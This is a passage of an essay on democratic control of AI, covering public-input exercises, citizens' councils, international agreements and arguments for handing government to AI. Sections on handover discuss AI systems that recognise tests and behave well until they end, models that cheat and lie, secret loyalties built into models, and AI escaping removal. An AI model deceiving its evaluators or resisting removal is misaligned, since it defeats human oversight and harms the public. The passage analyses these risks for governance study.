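The Odyssean Institute objects that the participants knew too little about language models, and it cites vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient". Some of the other statements it cites are more sensible than it suggests. Asking a model to flag questions it can't answer reliably is a reasonable response to a familiar fault. Another participant wrote that AI "should be controlled and have limits", which reads more like an answer to the question of whether companies should build powerful AI at all.

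In 2025 OpenAI ran an exercise it called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and give their reasons. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes, put off others and rejected the rest.

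Judging finished answers is easier than writing principles, and it shows what a principle means in practice. But the people who choose the questions and write the candidate answers limit what participants can say. The rankings also have the weaknesses of the comparisons used in preference training, since a majority's mild preference can hide the views of a minority with much more at stake.

Both companies kept the power to make the final decisions. Anthropic used one principle from the public constitution, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to train a model it released. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. The newsletter Obsolete calls this kind of exercise dressed-up "market research". The comparison is fair in that the public had no power to decide, though market research can still improve a product.

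Supporters also expect public involvement to restore trust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites Taiwan, where reforms that included online consultation reportedly helped raise citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. But 2014 was a year of mass protests, and Taiwan was unusually successful against COVID-19 in 2020, so the consultations may have caused only a small part of the rise.

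### Levels of control

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for how much power a company or government has given up. It adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from human to machine. The table applies the scale to rules about how far an AI model may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
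| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing recommendations from a democratic process |
| 2 | A democratic process writes the rules, but the company can veto or amend them in ways it has set out in advance |
| 3 | A democratic process writes the rules and the company must follow them if it can |
| 4 | As at Level 3, and the process starts automatically, for example before each new model |
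| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's exercise both reached Level 1. Anthropic or OpenAI could move to Level 3 on some matters for a trial period, perhaps two years, and keep others at a lower level.

A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people can do more harm than advice that a company may ignore. *Democratic AI is Possible* therefore also assesses whether participants are informed and representative, whether outsiders can understand the process, whether anyone could manipulate it, and whether the company can really bind itself. A promise that the board can revoke next month is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3.

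The scale measures how much power a company transfers over a given matter, so it has to be read together with a list of the matters. A company could let citizens make binding decisions about how its chatbot discusses religion (Level 3) but decide alone whether to release a model that could attack power stations (Level 0), even though the second decision could do much more harm.

### A council chosen at random

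In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public binding power through government contracts. A representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. They could use other constitutions for other customers, although Frazier expects many private buyers to prefer the approved ones.

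The council would save a lot of time. Even if its members worked full time, they would spend about 225 working years on the task in total. If each of roughly 260 million American adults studied the constitutions for a single hour, they would spend about 130,000 working years.

A council of 100 will usually reflect the public's view but can get it wrong on a close question. If 55 per cent of Americans would support a constitution after the same training as the council, a random council would have a majority for it about 82 per cent of the time. With 60 per cent support, it would have one about 97 per cent of the time. Choosing three constitutions makes such errors less serious, because the council doesn't have to settle on a single winner.

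The greater danger is influence over the council before it votes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would probably help compile the training material. It would also analyse the proposals and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. It could not choose a constitution itself, but an agenda-setter can have great influence over the result, as the example of Condorcet's cycle showed. AI companies would also supply many of the options. Allowing petitions helps, and the council could be better protected if it could call its own experts and reject all the proposals.

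Frazier's plan would require contractors to follow the chosen constitution, but only in models they sell to the government. A company could train one version for officials and another for everyone else. The council would also have no power over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, where OpenAI was running its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether to build it

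Obsolete objects that companies ask people how they would adjust a powerful technology but never whether it should exist. It argues that no one voted for machines designed to replace human labour, and that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether they should exist. It compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to governments having some say in its use.

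If Anthropic consulted 1,000 citizens and stopped because they told it to, its competitors could carry on. Only a law, and eventually an agreement between countries, could bind all of them. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The public could weigh these claims, and a legislature might well agree with him, but that wouldn't answer the complaint that his company acted before anyone asked the public. Obsolete predicts that the public would refuse, but that isn't certain. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent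 for the government to regulate AI, but many people who want a technology regulated also want to use it.

The legal default determines whether companies can proceed when legislators cannot agree. In most countries a company may develop a more powerful model unless a law forbids it, so a deadlocked legislature in effect permits it. If companies needed a licence first, as they do before selling a new drug, the same deadlock would stop them. The earlier rule for supermajorities helps to choose between these defaults. If a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal, those who want to proceed should have to win the wider agreement. This is a good reason to require approval for systems that might escape human control, but not for a model that sorts photographs.

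A permanent ban would need more support than a temporary one, because it would also deny cures and other benefits to people not yet born. A legislature could instead forbid a type of system until it votes otherwise. Such a law would put the decision where Obsolete proposes, without binding later voters, who may know much more about how to build the technology safely.

### Decisions that cross borders

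Even a perfectly democratic American decision about advanced AI would leave most of the people it affects without a vote. Collective Constitutional AI consulted only Americans, although people in many countries use Claude. If AI's worst effects could reach anyone, giving the people affected an equal say would mean consulting the whole world. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include only about 40 Americans, and about 350 from China and India combined.

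Seger and colleagues think that such a sample could give advice across borders, and note that Meta has already run consultations in many countries. The sample would have some claim to speak for people whose own governments don't let them vote. But it would have no army, courts or market to enforce its conclusions, and its organiser would need questions that mean the same thing in dozens of languages.

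Agreements between governments are easier to enforce, but they don't give citizens equal standing, since a Chinese citizen, for example, can't dismiss the officials who negotiate for China. Amodei prefers to start with a coalition of democracies that shares AI chips among its members, denies them to outsiders and admits other countries as they meet its standards. He told CBS that "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments might take years, and that he distrusted any single government with so much power. The coalition would reduce the risk of one government holding that power, but at first it would exclude China's 1.4 billion people, and it might speed up the race it is meant to control. Safety agreements with China on particular dangers, such as AI-designed diseases, would protect everyone without requiring the two sides to trust each other about much else.

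One country's laws can also protect people elsewhere. A foreign company that wants to sell an AI model in the EU must follow the EU's AI Act, and may find it cheaper to make a single version for every market. Americans may then benefit from a law they had no vote on, or lose a product they wanted.

Buchanan and Tullock advise leaving each decision to the smallest group that covers most of the people affected. On this advice, residents should decide whether to allow a data centre in their town, and nations should decide how their police use AI. Rules against models that could help to start a pandemic need to cover every country able to build such models. Few countries can build them now, which makes agreement among them easier than a treaty among nearly 200 states.

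### Which decisions deserve the time

A simple calculation shows when a slow decision is worthwhile. Suppose that each month's delay to a useful model costs 1, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A review would catch half of the dangerous ones. If a dangerous release would do harm of 1,000, the review saves

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10

on average, so it is worth a delay of up to ten months. If the harm would be only 50, the review is worth a delay of half a month. The permitted delay grows in proportion to the harm, which is why the same procedure cannot suit both a new voice for a chatbot and a model that could design a virus.

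Some delay also comes from settling disagreements about values, which better tests can't resolve. Who should decide therefore depends on what is uncertain as well as what is at risk.

| Decision | Suitable decision-maker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone may build systems that might escape human control | Legislatures, then an agreement between countries | Mistakes may be permanent and affect everyone |
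| How much risk of mass harm is acceptable | A legislature, advised by a citizens' assembly | People disagree about values, and the answer can apply to many models |
| How a model discusses contested subjects | A random council or several competing companies | Values differ, but mistakes are easy to correct |
| Whether a particular model meets the safety standard | An expert agency | The aim is already settled and the tests need skill |
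| How to stop an attack in progress | The company and the agency | Minutes matter |

Rose suggests a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts carry them out. The two tasks are harder to separate than this implies, because citizens can't say how much risk they would accept without some idea of how large the risk is, and experts who design a test have to decide which failures matter. The legislature should therefore set the standard in terms of results, as Frazier also recommends, and review it regularly. A rule that no model may give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon can stay useful through many changes in technology, whereas a rule about the size of a model may be useless within two years.

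Delegation also lets a government stop an AI system faster than it approves one. An agency could suspend a model within hours on reasonable suspicion, and the suspension could lapse after 60 days unless a court or legislative committee renewed it. That time limit would protect companies from a politically motivated agency, much as South Africa's voting rules protect citizens from an endless state of emergency. The most dangerous kinds of system would need approval from both the agency and the legislature.

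None of this works if the agency learns only what the companies choose to tell it. The owners of the block of flats needed an auditor their manager had not picked, and a legislature needs one the companies have not picked. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose employee-like access should let them see problems that an outside inspector would miss. But a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. They would be a more reliable check if the law required companies to admit them, a public body chose them, and they reported serious dangers directly to that body.

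## Whether AI systems should govern

Regulators, citizens' councils and outside evaluators are ways for people to keep control of AI. Handoverists would instead give control to aligned AI systems for people's benefit. Successionists, by contrast, want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. The case for handover has four steps.

1. Government exists to serve people's interests.
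2. An aligned AI could serve them better than politicians do.
3. People could know that an AI was aligned.
4. People may therefore rightly choose to put it in charge.

### Five proposals

Scott Alexander describes five arrangements, each giving AI more power than the last. In the first, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any president or general, and people still make the laws. In the second, a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president. In the third, every citizen has an AI representative trained on their political views. It negotiates with the other representatives and votes as the citizen would with more knowledge and time, and the citizen can always override it. Parekh lists the fourth as the Night Watchman, philosophers' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. In the fifth, which Alexander calls "God", people satisfy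 themselves that a godlike AI is aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes this to be the arrangement Alexander favours.

One objection to a godlike AI is that voters could not take back control once it had rearranged the world. This objection may not apply to an elected AI president, because voters could, at least in theory, refuse to re-elect it.

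### Government as a service

Alexander compares governing to collecting rubbish. He argues that a city should use robots if they collect rubbish more safely than people do, and he sees no reason to exempt presidents, who are supposed to be public servants. He thinks resistance comes partly from wanting a leader of one's own kind. He points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama were presumably looking for competence and good character.

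The comparison works for much of what governments do, such as processing tax returns, but it is weaker for choosing goals. Residents agree on what counts as clean streets, but they have what Valentini calls thick disagreements about abortion, inheritance and war. Alexander asks his readers to imagine an AI candidate whose opinions are closer to theirs than any human rival's. That could be true for one reader, but not for a whole electorate with opposing views. Each party would probably nominate its own AI, and voters would still have to choose between them.

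The other objection concerns standing. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in *The Silent Consensus* that people don't lose their standing as citizens when a neighbour has better judgment, and that a cleverer machine shouldn't change this. His point is close to Kolodny's. It applies equally to a human ruler who can't be removed, so it doesn't depend on wanting a leader who looks like oneself. The objection is strong against a godlike AI, but weaker against an elected AI president with ordinary powers, which would stand above citizens no more than a human president does.

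### Better than which politicians?

In Alexander's example, the AI candidate can't lie, wants nothing for itself and knows when to defer to others. Almost any candidate with those traits would beat a real politician, as an imaginary wise king would. But even an AI without perfect virtue would have some advantages. It could read every letter that citizens send and question millions of them about their troubles, which no minister can do.

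If copies of a single AI model ran every department, they would tend to make the same mistake everywhere at once. In Sah's terms, a government of ten thousand such officials would be closer to one ruler than to ten. Human officials make different mistakes, so one official's blunder usually stays in one department.

Alexander makes the more forceful argument that democracy may not be safe either. He expects that fifty more years of American political decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. If disaster would be equally bad under both systems and outweighs everything else, an AI with a 70 per cent chance of being good would be better than a democracy with a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster. This conclusion depends on the two percentages. The first is a guess about systems that nobody has built, and the second extends a recent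 trend in one country over half a century.

### Whether anyone could know

Researchers can test an AI more thoroughly than a human candidate, because they can run it through thousands of simulated crises, restart it from the same point, and examine its internal workings. If bad systems failed such tests at random, repeated testing would soon expose almost all of them. Suppose 70 per cent of the systems developers might produce are good and always pass, while a bad one has an even chance of passing each test. Among the systems that pass ten tests in a row, only about 1 in 2,400 would be bad.

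Now suppose that a tenth of the bad systems can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. They make up 3 per cent of all the systems, and they always pass. However many tests a system has passed, the chance that it is good can't rise above

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 95.9 per cent.

In the opening example, people needed to be 97.4 per cent sure that a ruler was good when a bad one would leave them 300 worse off. These tests could never make them that sure, so they would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings.

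Current methods are far from this. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie. Better methods may come, but people will apply them while they can still switch the system off, so the results will be weaker evidence of how it would behave once nobody could switch it off.

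### Who could remove it

Being able to remove a bad AI ruler changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose that over a hundred years a good AI ruler yields 10 a year, democracy yields 2, and a bad AI loses 30. After the first year, everyone can tell whether the AI is good or bad. If it is bad, people try to remove it. If they succeed, they return to democracy for the other 99 years. If they fail, the AI rules for the whole century. The table shows how likely a good AI would have to be to justify handing over power.

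| Chance that removal works | Bad AI loses 30 a year | Bad AI loses 300 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 99% | 7% | 43% |
| 100% | 4% | 27% |

If removal is certain to work, an AI ruler is worth trying even when it will probably rule badly, because failure means one bad year and success may bring a century of benefit. If removal is impossible, people need to be nearly certain beforehand that the AI will rule well. When a bad ruler loses 300 a year, even a 10 per cent chance that removal fails raises the required confidence from 27 to 80 per cent. The example favours handover because it assumes that people recognise a bad AI within a year, when a capable one might hide its faults until it was too strong to remove.

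A dismissed human president leaves office because officials, police and soldiers stop obeying the president's orders. If AI systems did those jobs, removing an AI president would depend on whether those systems obeyed the constitution or the president. One model might supply the president, the army and the software that counts the votes, and then a single flaw could disable every safeguard. Using systems from different developers would help, though models trained in similar ways may share faults. People would also need to keep the ability to govern. After thirty years of AI administration, few people might know how to run a health service, and voters could be afraid to dismiss a ruler they no longer trusted.

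A fixed term is safer than an open-ended one because people would have to act to keep the AI in power, rather than to remove it. Ackerman wanted emergency powers to lapse by default for the same reason. But a fixed term works only if something outside the AI's control enforces the limit when the term ends.

### Whether agreement is enough

If an overwhelming majority voted for an AI ruler after a fair debate, their agreement would answer part of Teslo's complaint, since she can't see where the consent of most of humanity comes into these plans. It would justify a trial much better than a permanent handover, which, like Locke's elected monarchy, would bind later generations who never agreed to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't use freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A vote for a permanent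 handover would likewise end the freedom to choose a government that was supposed to justify the handover.

A society might also hand power to AI systems without deciding to. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems negotiate its contracts, allocate its money and run its factories better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so competition pushes them to step aside. If this happens across the economy and then in government, people may lose control through many choices that each made sense, even though nobody plans a takeover and the AI systems never rebel. Ball rejects the belief that such an outcome is inevitable or very hard to avoid, which he calls "the silent consensus".

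This may be the most likely form of handover, and elections can't guard against it because the question never appears on a ballot. A legislature could list the powers that officials may not delegate to AI without a public vote, such as declaring war or postponing an election. Officials could still delegate ordinary tasks.

### Rule that people cannot follow

An AI government might serve people well and still be impossible for them to understand. The philosopher John Danaher raised this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He adapted it from Estlund's argument against epistocracy. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the procedures behind them. If an algorithm's reasoning is too complex to follow, citizens have to accept its decisions without being able to judge or challenge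 the reasons for them. He doubted that it would be enough either to limit such systems or to adapt to them, for instance by adding human reviewers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the value of being able to challenge a decision. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation to find people it thought had received too much welfare. The calculation spread their yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work, and the government left them to prove that they owed nothing. Lawyers, journalists and recipients worked out what was wrong. The government abandoned the method in 2019 and agreed the next year to refund A$721 million. Stopping Robodebt took years, even though it used simple arithmetic and ministers and officials were responsible for it. A fault in an AI system that weighed ten thousand factors would be much harder to find.

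A handoverist can reply that few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates. But economists outside the bank do, and they can tell the public when it is wrong. With an AI far more capable than any human expert, the critics might have to be AI systems too, and citizens would need some reason to trust those. Asking the AI to explain itself is only a partial remedy, because a system that argues better than anyone else can give a convincing explanation for a bad decision as well as a good one.

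Citizens could accept an AI's advice on a tax without following every calculation if independent experts could reproduce the forecast and a court could hear a complaint against it. The objection applies to a godlike AI that nobody could check or overrule, because citizens would have neither protection.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became a public dispute in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report of 25 November. Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Axios also quoted an internal slide, several years old, that referred to a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

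Amodei rejected the claim in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called handing government to AI a terrible idea. Supporters of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it is faster and more decisive than democracy. He answered that even if this were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks AI should often do.

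The analogy with autocracy is close for an AI that nobody can dismiss, but looser for an AI president who faces re-election, since autocrats don't face it. It is also unclear where doing tasks ends and governing begins. An AI that drafts every budget has a great deal of power even if a minister signs each one.

Critics doubted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in late 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans or other AI systems around. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark was a prediction, not a recommendation, and in the second he may have meant medical or driving decisions, which would fit the distinction he later drew. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't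 believe him* that support for handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

Rival executives used the moment to set themselves apart. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in return for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Yeni Şafak reports that competitors also worried privately about a political backlash, which gave them a commercial motive. Amodei complained, according to The Straits Times, that some heads of AI companies repeat slogans about AI being just a tool while their products are no different.

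Zvi opposes handover, but he thought the Axios account was uncharitable and found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. He criticizes the industry as a whole. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted, talk vaguely about democracy, and have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of systems much more capable than humans. He considers every alternative he has seen, except not building such systems, either worse or likely to collapse. If he is right, it matters little which executives sincerely oppose handover, because they are all building the systems that would lead to it.

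Nobody has carefully measured how common the view is. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety outside the AI companies hold some version of it, with a higher share in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, and her figure combines people who welcome handover with people who are resigned to it. One employee of a large AI company told her that handover wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying.

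### Rulers who no longer need people

Alexander's mildest proposal responds to a danger that would exist even if everyone rejected handover. Rulers have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that democracy was rare for most of the history of states and became common only after industrialisation. If democracy spread because ordinary workers had bargaining power, automation could reverse that spread, since workers can't threaten a ruler by striking when machines do their jobs.

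Soldiers matter more immediately, because they may hesitate to carry out orders, and automated soldiers that obeyed their commander would not. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and legislators managed to meet and vote it down within hours.

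Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They identified three dangers:

- A leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into a model, which stays hidden until the model controls something important.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

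Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. But an audit may not reveal a hidden loyalty, and testing a would-be AI ruler has the same difficulty.

The argument about workers is less certain than the one about soldiers. India was overwhelmingly agricultural when it adopted universal suffrage, so democracy can develop without an industrial working class. Oil states are a rough comparison, since a government funded by oil needs taxpayers less. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tended to make countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and in 2011 found no general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions may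 survive when rulers need their citizens less. But even oil states have human soldiers, so these cases can't show what would happen without them.

Alexander wants AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy because he thinks the alternatives fail. If the president commands them, the president can seize power. If three officials must all approve each order, they can conspire. Requiring more approvals makes a conspiracy harder, but it also slows the response to an attack.

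His name for the proposal, "Kemalist AI", suggests a problem with it. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Soldiers loyal to a principle have to interpret it, and their interpretation can conflict with the voters' choice. The danger is smaller if AI soldiers may refuse unlawful orders but may not act against a government on their own judgment. A court rather than the soldiers could settle disputes such as a contested election. That would give AI a veto over the worst abuses without letting it govern. People would still have to trust that the soldiers were built as promised.

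### AI that helps people decide

AI could also strengthen democracy by making agreement easier to reach. Dahl's assembly of 10,000 needed 208 days to hear everyone. A language model can read 10,000 statements in much less time and draft a statement that most of the writers might accept.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a small version of this idea, reported in the journal Science under the title *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through free and equal discussion. It works in four steps:

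1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A simulated election among those predicted rankings picks a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI system's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated the AI statements as clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected dissenting criticisms without overriding the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

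The system's advantage over human mediators was modest, and those mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals. The participants also had nothing to gain by holding out, because the statements were not binding. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, wide agreement is hard to reach mainly because people hold out for a larger share. If a statement decided who paid for a new road, participants would have reason to exaggerate their objections, and the system would learn from those exaggerations.

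Even a partial reduction in the effort of reaching agreement could give minorities more protection as well as save time. In the earlier numerical example, cutting that effort to an eighth raised the best threshold for approving a decision from half of the group to three quarters.

AI representatives would go further by voting in their owners' place. Their errors matter less if they are random than if they lean one way. Suppose that 48 per cent of citizens support a proposal and 52 per cent oppose it. The representatives wrongly record 5 per cent of supporters as opponents and 10 per cent of opponents as supporters. The recorded support is then

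0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.10 = 50.8 per cent,

and the proposal passes against the majority's wishes. A slight lean in one company's model could do this without anyone intending it. Owners could override their representatives, but only on votes they noticed, and the point of having a representative is to avoid watching every vote.

Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali would object even to perfectly accurate AI representatives. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), they assess proposals for using language models to summarise opinions, combine them and predict how people would vote. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result stays the same. Predicting how someone would vote gives that person no part in the decision. People whose interests and values conflict also need a fair procedure that everyone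 can see, and a model's summary can't replace one.

An instrumentalist would reject the first argument but could still accept the second, because a hidden calculation is easier to rig than a public count. But Lazar and Manuali's warning applies less to the Habermas Machine if people vote on its statement afterwards, because the simulated election then only chooses what to put before them. Whoever controls the system still has some power to set the agenda.

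Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to strengthen public debate, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. One such use could address a problem Alexander sees with direct votes in California, where he says interest groups propose measures with appealing titles and hide large payments to themselves near the bottom. An AI assistant could find the payment and show the clause to the voter, who could check it against the published text before voting in person.
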